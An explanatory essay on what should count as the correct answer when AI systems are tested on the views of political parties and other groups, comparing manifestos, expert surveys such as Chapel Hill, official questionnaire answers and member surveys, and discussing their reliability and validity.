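# What counts as the correct answer when an AI is tested on a group's views

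## How an AI is scored on a group's views

Chatbots built on large language models answer questions about where political parties, churches, trade unions and other groups stand on public issues, and researchers have begun to test how accurate the answers are. A tester asks an AI about a group's views and compares the reply with an answer key, which is whatever the tester has chosen to count as correct. For a political party, the key could be its manifesto (the programme it publishes before an election), the judgement of political scientists, the party's own replies to questionnaires, the votes and statements of its politicians, or a survey of its members. These sources can differ, so an AI that does well against one may do badly against another.

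How an AI describes a group's views matters in elections because some voters use AI to learn about their choices. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. In the poll, 21% had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow calls these users few, which is fair as a share, but a fifth of American adults is tens of millions of people. The poll asked about candidates and ballot issues rather than parties, so it gives only an indirect idea of how many people ask a chatbot where a party stands.

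NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) includes a conversation that would be hard to score. Adam Johnson of West Virginia went through his ballot with ChatGPT and raised immigration in the Senate race. ChatGPT set out the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. Her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT wrote that it had "avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence". Holding back was correct if the answer key is what the candidate has put on record, but the reply left out useful information if the key is what a well-informed observer would expect of a Democrat running for the Senate.

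### Four tasks

A prompt such as "What does this party think about nuclear power?" can be read in at least four ways, each with its own standard for a correct answer.

The simplest task is to report a group's stated position, where the correct answer is whatever the group has publicly declared. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) includes this task in a benchmark of language models for German public administration. Its answer key comes from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice website that compares a voter's answers on policy statements with those of the parties. Each prompt names a party, an election year and a policy statement, and the model has to pick whether the party answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". The key holds 4,788 official answers from 64 parties over four federal elections, and it excludes any statement on which a party gave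 no position. Since 47.5% of the official answers are "agree", a model that always picked "agree" would score 47.5%, regardless of the party.

Dalerci and colleagues distinguish this task from the study of political bias. A model can correctly report that a party opposes a speed limit without leaning towards that party. Researchers have used voting advice applications to study both.

Even within reporting, testers who use the same kind of answer key can disagree about which answers deserve marks. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, also start from parties' official answers, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer. But they give the model a passage to read, normally based on the party's own explanation of its answer. In some runs they remove the passage, rewrite it to make the stance vague, or add a conflicting passage from an opposing party. When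 the passage is removed, the correct response is to tell the user that the evidence is missing, and a model that supplies the party's stance from memory loses marks even if the stance is accurate. The same answer would earn full marks in the test by Dalerci and colleagues, where the model has only its memory to draw on.

Peters and colleagues at one point call the party's official answer the "ground-truth stance". "Ground truth" is the usual machine-learning term for the labels researchers use to score a model's output. It suits photographs, where anyone can check that the animal is a cat. But the choice of source for a party's views is disputed, and "ground truth" makes one source sound like the fact itself, which "answer key" does not.

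Arguing or answering in the group's voice is a different task from reporting its position. The tester might ask for the case against Sunday shopping as a member of a religious party would make it. No single text is correct, so the natural standard is whether members would accept the argument as theirs and whether they could tell it from one that a real member wrote. An AI can report the position accurately and still fail this test. For example, if it argues from the working hours of shop staff when members object because of the sabbath, they would not recognise the reasons, even though the conclusion is right.

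When a tester wants an AI to simulate the spread of opinion among a party's members, the correct answer is the distribution that a good survey of real members would show. The AI might produce answers for a thousand imaginary members. If real members split 55 to 45 and all the imaginary ones side with the majority, the AI has identified the majority view but badly understated the disagreement within the party. This error matters to anyone who wants to know whether a party is likely to divide over an issue, and testing the AI only on the party's position would never reveal it.

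When an AI is asked to place a group on a scale, it answers with a number. The scale political scientists use most runs from left to right, often from 0 to 10. The left end stands roughly for redistribution and generous public services, and the right end for low taxes and free markets. Views on tradition, authority and immigration also affect placement, to a degree that varies by country. The correct answer is usually an average from an expert survey in which political scientists place parties on such scales. The best known is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES). If the experts' average for a party is 3 and the AI answers 5, the AI has placed the party two points too far to the right. Unlike a reply of "agree" or "disagree", a placement can be nearly right. But a single number can hide large differences between parties. A party that wants higher pensions and closed borders may land near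 5, next to a party with moderate views on both, so an AI could place both correctly without knowing how their views differ.

### Position and salience

A group's position on an issue is whether it is for or against, and how strongly. Salience is how much attention the group gives the issue, whatever its position. Suppose two parties both want to close every nuclear power station, but one opens its manifesto with the demand and the other gives it a line on page 80. They hold the same position, but the issue is less salient for the second party, which will probably trade the demand away in coalition talks. An AI that describes nuclear closure as the second party's main cause misleads voters, even though it has the party's position right.

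The strength of a view is also easy to confuse with its salience. A party can hold an extreme view on a subject it rarely raises. Peters and colleagues check the strength of an answer's language separately from its stance. One of their criteria is whether the AI's answer softens the party's rhetoric, so an answer can earn a mark for its stance and lose one for its tone.

Answer keys differ in how well they capture the direction of a party's view and the attention it gives an issue. The share of a manifesto that a party devotes to a subject directly indicates attention. A questionnaire with agree, disagree and neutral options clearly records direction but almost nothing about attention, because the party gives one answer to each statement whether the issue is its founding cause or one it had never discussed before.

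### Reliability and validity

Any answer key can be judged on its reliability and validity, two old ideas from the theory of measurement. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is meant to capture. The *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) provides both the average expert judgement for each party and the individual judgements behind it, so anyone can calculate how widely the experts differ. If ten experts all put a party between 3 and 4, the placement looks reliable. It could still be invalid, because all ten might be working from the same impression of the party, formed years ago under a leader who has since left.

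Unreliability produces random error, which scatters in all directions, while bias is error that leans consistently in one direction. Methodologists disagree about whether scores with a lot of random error can be valid. Some accept them if they are correct on average, and others insist that a valid measure be free of both kinds of error. Being correct on average may be good enough for someone studying a hundred parties at once. It is less adequate for testing an AI, because each item is marked separately and a good answer loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

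The fullest account of validity for political scientists is by Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*. They call a measurement valid when the scores meaningfully capture the ideas in the concept behind them, and they divide the path from concept to score into four levels. At the top is the background concept, the whole collection of meanings that people attach to a term. Below it is the systematized concept, the particular meaning that a researcher adopts and defines. Then comes the indicator, which is the procedure for scoring, and last the scores themselves. For a party and nuclear power the levels might run as follows:

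- background concept: what the party thinks about nuclear power;
- systematized concept: what its leadership commits itself to before an election;
- indicator: a trained reader's classification of the energy chapter in the manifesto;
- score: "against".

Adcock and Collier want researchers to judge validity only against the systematized concept, meaning the specific definition the researcher has chosen. In their example, someone asks whether Mexico before 2000, the year its long-dominant party handed over power, deserves 5 out of 10 for democracy. Nobody can answer that without first settling on a definition of democracy. A critic might then object that the score fails to capture the chosen definition, which is a measurement problem, or that the definition itself is poor, which better scoring can't fix.

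Complaints about an AI's answer key divide in the same way. A critic who objects that a manifesto gives the wrong picture of a party may mean that the reader misclassified a paragraph, which a second reader can fix. Or the critic may mean that what leaders print before an election is not the party's view at all, and more careful reading can't resolve that. Parties leave unusually wide room for this second kind of disagreement because, as Budge (1993) points out in *Parties, Programs and Policies*, they exist at many levels of society at once, among voters, activists, local legislators and governments, and in affiliated bodies ranging from labour unions to sports clubs. "The party's view" could be the view held at any of these levels.

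Adcock and Collier warn that when a background concept has several competing meanings, the verdict on a measure's validity may differ for each. They add that established usage limits the plausible definitions, and that a researcher can defend one of them by showing that it suits the purpose at hand. It seems right to ask for the same defense from anyone who designs an AI test. One answer key is unlikely to work equally well for a voter who wants to know what a party will do in office and a journalist who wants to know whether its members are restless.

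### One answer under four keys

The source used to judge an AI's answer can affect whether it counts as correct. In an invented example, a tester asks an AI for a party's position on the statement "air travel should be taxed more", and the AI answers "agree". The party's manifesto doesn't mention the subject, and its official answer on a voting advice website is "neutral". Political scientists rate the party as fairly green, and in a survey, 62% of its members agree with the statement.

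| Answer key | What the key contains | Mark for "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Nothing on air travel | Unscorable |
| Official answer | "Neutral" | Half right |
| Expert rating | Fairly green | Right |
| Survey of members | 62% agree | Right |

If the party's manifesto is the standard and contains no position on an item, the tester has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. The tester can drop the item or accept only the reply that the party has published no position, in which case "agree" is an error.

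The half mark under the official answer depends on the marking rule. Here "disagree" counts as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "agree" as +1, and the score is 1 minus half the distance between the AI's answer and the answer treated as correct. The AI's "agree" is one step from the party's "neutral", so it scores 1 − ½ = ½. It would have scored 0 if the party had answered "disagree". If only exact matches counted, "agree" would also score 0 against "neutral".

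The experts judged the party's general attitude to the environment without considering air travel. The tester inferred that a fairly green party would want to tax flights. That is a reasonable guess, but parties make exceptions, and one whose voters live on islands might well make one for flights.

The members' survey supports "agree" only because the tester reduced the responses to the majority view. If the task had been to simulate the spread of opinion, the correct result would have been 62% agreement, and an AI that simulated every member as agreeing would have been off by 38 points.

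A rival AI that answered "neutral" would score higher than this one against the official answer, but lower against the experts' and members' answers. Yet all four answer keys may be accurate. The party did leave air travel out of its manifesto and did answer "neutral", perhaps because its leaders knew that most members favoured the tax and most voters did not.

People disagree about what the answer key should be based on. Some hold that a party's published programme is the correct answer, and political scientists have long classified manifestos sentence by sentence to measure it. Others trust the pooled judgement of experts. A third group uses the party's official answers and its politicians' votes and statements. A fourth would let the members decide, through a survey or by recognising an AI's account as their own. The disagreement involves four questions. How far do the sources agree about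 the same party? Do parties publish what they intend? Is the group its leaders, its members, or the procedures by which it decides its position? And how much does an AI's score depend on the key, given that errors in the key also limit the score even a perfect answer can expect?

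## The view that the published programme is the correct answer

A manifesto is the closest most parties come to an official statement of their views. The party publishes it under its own name, on a known date, and voters can read it before they vote. Many parties also require a conference or an elected committee to approve the text, which gives it more authority than a minister's remark in an interview. Activists, legislators and ministers may disagree, but the party issues one programme for all of them. If an AI gets the party's policy wrong, the tester can cite the page that contradicts the answer.

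Manifestos also survive, so researchers can still read what the parties of 1950 printed, even though it is too late to send those parties a questionnaire. Political scientists founded the Manifesto Research Group in 1979 to do this systematically. They took David Robertson's classification scheme for British parties and extended it to other countries, aiming to cover the whole content of election programmes since the Second World War (Volkens 2002, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*). Their work continues as the Manifesto Project, long called the Comparative Manifesto Project. By 2011 it had coded more than 3,000 manifestos from over 650 parties (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues 2011, *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*). Bara, in *Parties Reflect Public Concerns*, credits the project with showing that researchers can build reliable time series of party preferences from these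 documents.

The defenders' best evidence is that manifesto scores show movement over time that expert surveys mostly miss. McDonald, Mendes and Kim (2006), in *Cross-temporal and cross-national comparisons of party left-right positions*, examined 924 manifestos by 81 parties in 17 Western countries, from the late 1940s to 1998. Differences between the parties' long-run averages accounted for about 65% of the variation in left-right scores. The rest had to be noise, real movement or a mixture. To separate them, McDonald and colleagues fitted an equation to each party's series that predicts each score from the previous one, and they found systematic movement in a third of the parties. In expert surveys, a party's average rating barely changes from one survey to the next. Experts also give parties of the same family, such as social democrats, roughly the same score in every country, whereas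 manifesto scores reflect national differences.

An answer key that changes over time matters when a test question specifies a date. An AI that describes a party of the 1990s by its reputation from the 1970s would do well against a fixed key but badly against the party's 1990s manifestos. Klingemann and colleagues also needed dated programmes in 1994, when they checked whether governments carried out what the parties had promised. But McDonald and colleagues' finding covers a third of the parties. For the rest, they have no comparable evidence that the changes in the scores are more than noise.

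### From sentences to percentages

A tester can use a manifesto directly, by looking up what it contains on each item. Comparing thousands of manifestos requires numbers, and the Manifesto Project produces them in three steps, which Lowe and colleagues describe:

1. A trained coder divides the manifesto into quasi-sentences. A quasi-sentence expresses one policy proposition, and may be a whole sentence or part of one.
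2. The coder assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, such as "Protectionism: Positive". The categories belong to seven broad domains, one of which is the economy.
3. The project counts the quasi-sentences in each category and divides by the total number in the manifesto, which gives a percentage for each category.

In *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, Benoit (2011) works through a passage from a New Zealand National Party manifesto. In one sentence, the party describes joblessness as a waste of productive effort and commits itself to full employment and the dignity of labour. The project's official coding splits this sentence into three quasi-sentences. The waste of effort is coded as "Productivity: Positive", full employment as "Economic Goals" and the dignity of labour as "Labour Groups: Positive".

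Most readers would call this a sentence about unemployment. In the data it becomes one count in each of three categories, none of which is unemployment. That may not matter to someone comparing the general outlook of parties over fifty years. But a tester who wants to know whether the National Party favoured full employment would find the answer in the manifesto, not in the percentages. "The manifesto is the correct answer" can therefore mean that the answer key is either the document itself or the coded data. Most of the criticism below concerns the coded data.

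### Two left-right scales

Most users of the data want a single left-right number for each party. The project's own scale, known as Rile, draws on 26 of the 56 categories, 13 that count as left and 13 that count as right. If L is the number of left sentences, R the number of right sentences and N the number of all sentences in the manifesto, then

Rile = 100 × (R − L) / N.

Lowe and colleagues propose replacing it with a logit scale, which uses the natural logarithm of a ratio:

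logit score = log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)].

The added halves keep the formula usable when a manifesto has no left or no right sentences at all.

Suppose a manifesto has 200 sentences, of which 30 are right and 60 left. Its Rile score is 100 × (30 − 60) / 200 = −15, and its logit score is log(30.5 / 60.5), or about −0.68. The party then adds 100 sentences on subjects that belong to neither side, such as sport and digital public services. Its Rile score becomes 100 × (−30) / 300 = −10, as if the party had moved towards the centre. Its logit score stays at −0.68, because the numbers of right and left sentences have not changed.

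Whether that five-point change is a mistake depends on how parties compete. Budge and the project's other founders designed the data around saliency theory, which holds that parties seldom take opposite sides in their programmes and compete instead by emphasising the subjects on which voters trust them. On that theory, a party that gives a smaller share of its manifesto to left-wing themes has become less left-wing in what it offers voters. Lowe and colleagues use a spatial theory, in which a party has a position on each issue and can write more about other issues without changing that position. They regard the five-point change as an error, and this effect is one reason Rile scores cluster towards the middle.

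Their case for the logarithm begins with how a reader would notice a change of policy. If a party's last manifesto had 50 sentences in favour of European integration and 20 against, a reader would hardly notice one more sentence against in the new manifesto. If the last one had 10 in favour and 4 against, one more against would look more like a shift. Each extra sentence therefore adds less as the party writes more on the subject, which is how a logarithm behaves.

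An older alternative, (R − L) / (R + L), also ignores neutral sentences but reaches its limits too easily. *How to scale coded text units without bias* (Benoit, Laver and colleagues, 2012) compares a manifesto of one right-wing sentence and 99 neutral ones with a manifesto of 100 right-wing sentences. Both get the maximum score of 1. On the logit scale they would score about 1.1 and 5.3.

A tester who has asked an AI to place a party from 0 to 10 cannot compare the answer directly with a Rile or logit score. Rile scores could in theory run from −100 to 100 but mostly fall between about −50 and 50, and the logit scale has no endpoints. Lowe and colleagues warn that a logit score of zero does not mean the party is in the centre, since the centre depends on the other parties in the country. The tester must either find a way to convert the scores or compare only the order of the parties.

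### How well coders agree

All of this depends on coders putting sentences in the right categories, and usually one person codes each manifesto, only once. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) tested how much another coder's numbers would differ in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*. They gave trained coders sample texts whose official coding the project had already published, and compared the coders with one another and with the official version. According to Benoit's slides, the test ran online, the texts came from the project's training material, and 17 coders completed one text and 12 the other. The researchers had already divided the texts into quasi-sentences, so the coders only had to choose the categories.

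Mikhaylov and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In an example on Benoit's slides, two coders sort ten articles into two classes and agree on six. Kappa is only 0.09, because they would be expected to agree on between five and six by chance.

The coders of the manifestos scored roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is clearly better than chance but far too low for a key used to mark individual answers. Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification is "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

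The errors also affect scores on the left-right scale. In one test on Benoit's slides, the official coding gave a text a Rile score of 25.2, while the median coder's version came to 5.96. A party can therefore look firmly right-wing or close to neutral depending on who coded its manifesto. The gap doesn't prove that the coders were wrong, since the official coding is also one expert's judgement. Dividing the text into quasi-sentences adds further error, which the experiment excluded. When coders had to divide a text of well over a hundred quasi-sentences themselves, their counts had a standard deviation of 19.

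Benoit explains that the project's own reliability figure was the correlation between the category percentages a coder produces on a training document and those in the official coding. This is an easier test than agreement on each sentence. If a coder wrongly moves five sentences out of a category and five others into it, the category's percentage is still correct even though ten sentences are miscoded. But users of the data work with the percentages, so it is reasonable to test those as well.

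In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge defend the data on broader grounds. They argue that the estimates have held up in a wide variety of research, which would be surprising if they were mostly noise. They accept that all the estimates contain error, but argue that one of the two existing assessments of random error strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. They offer a new method derived from classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error.

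Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009) made an earlier attempt to put a margin of error on the scores in *Treating Words as Data with Error*. They draw sentences at random from a coded manifesto, allowing repeats, until they have a new text of the same length, and then recalculate the score. Repeating this many times shows how far the score might have varied if the party had written a slightly different manifesto from the same position. For the invented manifesto with 30 right and 60 left sentences out of 200, Rile would be −15 with a 95% interval from about −24 to −6. That interval is wide even though it assumes that every sentence is in the right category.

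McDonald and Budge's defence works better for researchers who compare hundreds of manifestos than for an AI test, which marks answers one at a time. The errors are also not all random. Benoit and colleagues report that coders tend to misuse the category "Political Authority: Positive", which counts as right-wing.

### Attention and position

Even perfect coding would give a tester only counts, which mostly measure how much attention a party gives each subject. Budge and colleagues wrote in 2001 that party programmes "endorse the same position, with only minor exceptions", so they saw attention as the thing to measure. Some categories are opposed pairs, such as those for and against protectionism, and the balance between the two indicates the party's position. For many subjects, though, the percentage shows how much the party wrote but little about what it wants.

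In *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, Benoit and Laver question whether counting is the best measure of attention. One strongly worded sentence may outweigh a dozen mild ones, and an issue with its own chapter heading stands out more than one scattered through the text. Parties rarely state which issues matter least to them, since that would offend the voters who care about those issues. Salience is also relative, so adding fishing to the list of issues reduces the shares of all the others, though it doesn't change a party's position on taxation.

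Party positions on immigration can be misleading when researchers derive them from categories that weren't designed to measure them. In *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions*, Ruedin (2017) describes a study, conducted with Laura Morales, of 283 manifestos from seven European countries between 1993 and 2013. They had people code the manifestos on immigration, both sentence by sentence and with a checklist for the whole document. Both methods agreed well with expert surveys. Positions derived from the Manifesto Project's categories did not, because before 2014 the codebook bundled immigration with other subjects. A crude count of how much each party wrote about immigration, which assumed that parties that write more are more hostile, matched the experts better than those positions did.

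The project later introduced subcategories in the 2014 version of its codebook. Ruedin expected these to improve the immigration scores for recent elections, though they can't correct the older data. *The best of both worlds*, by Lehmann and Burst of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, where the project is based, examines using automatic classifiers to support human coders.

Ruedin's results are encouraging for using manifestos as an answer key, provided that someone reads them with the specific question in mind. The manifestos contained the parties' positions on immigration, but those positions were lost when the text was coded into the old categories. Trained coders using the checklist needed only 10% to 20% of the time that sentence-by-sentence coding took, with no loss of validity. Someone who needs party positions on thirty policy statements would probably do better to give readers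 the manifestos and the statements than to infer the positions from 56 categories.

### When there is no manifesto

The case for manifestos assumes that a manifesto exists. Kostas Gemenis showed in 2012 that the project had coded a significant number of other documents, such as leaders' speeches and newspaper reports, in place of missing programmes. Benoit and colleagues set out his findings in their reply. In Greece, the substitutes made the communist KKE and the left-wing SYN look like parties of the right, because leaders' speeches contain a lot about strong government and national harmony, which the project counts as right-wing themes. Speeches also contain more material that fits no category, which enlarges N and pulls Rile towards zero.

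Benoit and colleagues accept the diagnosis but think that better scales can reduce the damage. They rescored the Greek parties with a logit scale limited to economic policy, which leaves out the two troublesome categories and ignores uncoded text. For the 1996 election, the KKE, the socialist PASOK and the conservative New Democracy then lined up as they do in expert surveys. SYN's position was still too uncertain to distinguish from either PASOK's or New Democracy's. A new formula can exclude irrelevant sentences, but it can't supply policy commitments that a speech never contained. Gemenis wanted the project to find the real manifestos, and Benoit and colleagues agree that this would improve the collection.

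Some entries have no document from the election they cover. McDonald and colleagues, who defend the data, say the project filled some gaps with estimates based on the party's manifesto from an earlier election. They removed these estimates before looking for movement, since a copied score makes a party look more stable than it was. Hansen (2008) also found problems in the Danish data in *Back to the archives*, where coders could not place nearly a third of the average manifesto in any category.

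These gaps undermine the two advantages of manifestos, which are that the party adopted the text and that the text has a date. A leader's speech may be a good guide to the party, but no conference voted for it. Before using the data as an answer key, a tester should check what kind of document each party's score is based on.

### Manifestos as an AI answer key

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, used the Manifesto Project's percentages to test seven language models on eight parties. The four Japanese parties, with data from the 2021 election, were the Liberal Democrats, the Communists, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito. The four South Korean parties, with data from the 2020 election, were the Democratic Party, the United Future Party, the Justice Party and the People Party. The models, which included Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answered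 from memory with no documents to consult. Several date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better.

The researchers chose ten categories from the codebook and asked about each in two ways. In the placement task, a model had to rate one party's emphasis on an issue at one of four levels. The correct level depended on the share of the manifesto devoted to the issue: below 1%, from 1% to 5%, from 5% to 10%, or 10% and above. In the comparison task, the model saw the names of all four parties from a country and had to pick the ones that emphasised the issue most and least. Attia and Chudziak compared the results with the best score possible from always giving the same answer.

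| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party, exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party, within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models compared parties well but placed them less accurately than a fixed reply would have. Answering "not a stated priority" to every placement question would have scored 37.9%. Refusals explain part of the shortfall, as Claude Sonnet declined to answer 54% of its placement questions. But refusals made up only 13.8% of all placement answers, and excluding them would raise the models' accuracy to just 26%.

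The wrong placements still contained some information. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels a model had given each one separately, the ranking identified the party that emphasised an issue most 52.8% of the time, close to the 60.0% from direct comparison on the same cases. Models generally set the levels too high, calling an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% in the answer key.

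In a further run, the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties into the prompt, and placement accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%. They take this as a sign that the models could use the scale but had lacked the facts. This evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because a model can copy a level from the prompt without being able to translate its own impression of a party into a level.

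The answer key may explain some of the inflated placements. According to Attia and Chudziak, the prompt offered verbal labels, from "not really addressed" through "a minor mention" and "a moderate focus" to "a core priority", without the percentages behind them. A party that spread its manifesto evenly over 56 categories would give each about 1.8%. An issue with 4% has more than twice that share, so a well-informed analyst could fairly call it a moderate focus, but in the key it is a minor mention. The comparison task avoids this problem because it needs no cut-offs. The cut-offs also make the key sensitive to coding errors. In a manifesto of 200 sentences, moving one sentence into a category can raise that category's share from 0.5% to 1%, which moves it to a higher level.

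Attia and Chudziak had to exclude the category "Economic Goals" from their main results because its name was misleading. It sounds like a measure of how much a party cares about the economy, and the models confidently rated it a core priority for parties with detailed economic programmes. In the codebook, it covers only general economic statements that fit no more specific category. A party with a detailed programme therefore scores low on it, because its proposals count under taxation, regulation and so on. The models' answers were sensible given the question's wording but were scored as wrong. Attia and Chudziak caught the problem because they checked the codebook as well as the category names. A tester who relied on the names would have reported the mismatch as ignorance on the models' part.

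How they read the answers also made a difference. They checked whether each model's comparisons agreed with its own placements. The two gave the same top party 86.2% of the time when the verdict was read from a final line that the model wrote in a fixed format. When they instead searched the model's prose for phrases such as "the most" and took the nearest party name, agreement fell to 58.0%. In about a quarter of the replies, this search returned the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis.

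As Attia and Chudziak point out, all these results concern salience, so the scores don't measure accuracy on where parties stand.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), treats party manifestos as authoritative in a chapter on British political deliberation and uses a language model to extract the parties' stances from them. Another chapter, on Switzerland, builds a picture of each party from its lawmakers' records and examines whether this covers a wider range of views than the party's official communications. Using different sources is defensible because the chapters have different purposes.

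Having a model extract the stances avoids the 56 categories and is much cheaper than human coding. There is good evidence that this can work for positions. Benoit and Laver describe an earlier study in which three language models summarised each manifesto's content on an issue, then scored the party's position from 1 to 7. The average scores correlated at about 0.90 with expert surveys on five of the six issues. The match with experts was weaker when Benoit and Laver adapted the method to salience.

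When a language model extracts the answer key from party manifestos, it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. If both models read a vague pledge to "review" nuclear power as opposition, the tested model's wrong answer is marked correct. Having people check a sample of the extracted stances against the manifestos would show how often this happens. The extracting model also needs the option of returning "no position", because manifestos leave out many subjects, sometimes on purpose. A stance that the model fills in from its general knowledge of the party is not part of the published programme.

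## The view that expert judgement is the correct answer

Defenders of expert surveys ask many specialists where a party stands and treat the average of their answers as the party's position. A political scientist who has followed a country's parties for twenty years can often place a party on a subject that its manifesto leaves out, because she has also followed its votes, its leaders' speeches and the quarrels between its factions. She isn't running for office, so she gains nothing by making the party's policy sound vaguer or more popular than it is.

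Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues argue in *Reliability and validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill expert surveys* that nobody can observe a party's position directly, so researchers have to infer it from manifestos, debates, votes and speeches. Because this evidence is so varied, it makes sense to ask experts who can weigh all of it. The knowledge they need is specialised but not secret, since parties work hard to tell the public where they stand. Researchers can also ask experts the same question about every party in every country, even where party programmes are thin or parliaments keep poor records of votes.

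Hooghe and colleagues quote a further argument from Benoit and Laver's 2006 book on party policy. When two measures of a party conflict, researchers tend to settle it by asking someone who knows the country, but each side may then quote the specialist who agrees with it. A survey avoids this by asking all the specialists the same thing and reporting their collective view.

Expert ratings have also become the usual standard for testing AI. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, used them as the benchmark for the three language models described earlier that read manifestos, although the experts had been told to use everything they knew about a party. Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, observe that researchers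 who estimate party positions with language models still treat Chapel Hill as the benchmark. They run the survey themselves, but the observation seems fair.

Hooghe and colleagues, who defend expert surveys, consider them appropriate only where documents lack reliable information and experts have it. By that rule, a tester should check the manifesto to find out whether a party promised to raise the pension age, but ask experts whether its leadership has since become less committed to the promise.

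### How the Chapel Hill survey works

The Chapel Hill team has run its survey in Europe since 1999. Rovny and colleagues report that 609 political scientists completed the seventh and latest wave between 10 October and 17 December 2024. The wave covers 279 parties in 31 countries: every European Union member except Luxembourg, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

The team looks for researchers who have published on a country's parties or on European integration. For the 2002 and 2006 waves it left out graduate students, party officials and journalists. Most of the people it contacts don't take part. About 43% of 632 experts responded in 2006, and Bakker and colleagues report that 23% of 1,803 did in the 2019 wave.

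A typical question specifies whose position the expert should rate, for which period, and what the numbers mean. One question is how the party's leadership stood towards European integration in a particular year, on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour), with 4 as neutral. Most policy questions use a scale from 0 to 10. On one, 0 means strongly favouring better public services and 10 means strongly favouring lower taxes. This scale treats these goals as a trade-off, so an expert has no obvious place to put a party that promises both.

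On many issues, the experts rate both the party's position and the issue's salience, meaning how important it is to the party. They may skip any question or party they don't know well. The party's published score is the mean of the remaining answers.

The 2024 wave included two new questions, on whether parties want to limit the power of the executive and whether they want the government to have influence over judges. Manifestos are a poor source on these questions because a party that hopes to control the courts is unlikely to say so in print. The experts rated radical right parties as by far the least supportive of these checks on government. Expert ratings are useful where manifestos leave out a party's position, but the tester may then have no document to check them against.

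### How much the experts disagree

The median number of experts per party was 12 in the Chapel Hill survey and 16 in Benoit and Laver's. In Benoit and Laver's survey, the median standard deviation (roughly how far individual answers typically lie from the average) was 3.3 on a 20-point scale, so experts rating the same party often differed by several points.

Averaging the experts' answers reduces the error. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so with 16 experts it is about 0.8 if the standard deviation is 3.3, and 0.75 if it is 3.

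Suppose two parties have average scores of 9 and 10, each with a standard error of 0.75. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.75² + 0.75²), or about 1.06. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from roughly −1.1 to 3.1, so the second party could be about three points to the right of the first or a point to its left. A tester could be confident of the order only if the averages were at least about two points apart. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the same experts rate both parties, and an expert who places every party too far to the left does not distort the gap. Even so, an AI that reverses the order of these two parties has not clearly made a mistake.

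Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, object to using standard errors here at all. A pollster who interviews more voters gets closer to what voters think, which is what the pollster wants to know. But a researcher consults experts to find out where a party stands, and if most of them are mistaken, a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of their mistaken view. A standard error of 0.75 is best treated as a minimum, because it leaves out any error the experts share.

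Hooghe and colleagues found that experts agree most about parties' positions on broad dimensions such as left and right, and least about more abstract matters, such as how important European integration is to a party and how much it divides the party. In 2002 they asked experts which of eight European issues divided each party internally, but the answers were so unreliable that they dropped the question. Experts also agree more about large parties, Western parties, extreme parties and issues that parties talk about a lot, and less about parties whose own members disagree. An expert answer key will therefore usually be better for the main parties on the main issues than for a small party on a minor issue.

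### Budge's objection

Budge argued in 2000 that nobody knows what the experts are rating. As Whitefield et al. (2007) describe the objection, an expert who places "the party" may be thinking of its leaders, its activists or its voters, and may be judging its rhetoric or its votes in parliament. One expert may also have the current year in mind, while another relies on an impression built up over a decade.

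If Budge is right, the experts' average may not match the position of any group in the party. Suppose six experts think of a party's leaders and answer 6, while four think of its activists and answer 3. The mean is 4.8, which is wrong for both the leaders and the activists.

One reply is to write better questions. Chapel Hill's questions on Europe name the party leadership and the year. Another set of expert surveys, from 2007 and 2008, asks for the official position "as represented by the main party leaders" and has a separate question on internal divisions, according to its *Integrated codebook*. This deals with much of the problem, but not every question is this specific. In the codebook for Chapel Hill's 2019 wave, the general left-right item refers only to the position of "the party", and many AI tests ask about left-right placement.

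Whitefield et al. report another reply, that random errors cancel out when the experts' scores are averaged. Averaging does not remove bias, however. If a party's activists were well to the left of its leaders, every expert who had the activists in mind when scoring would pull the average to the left.

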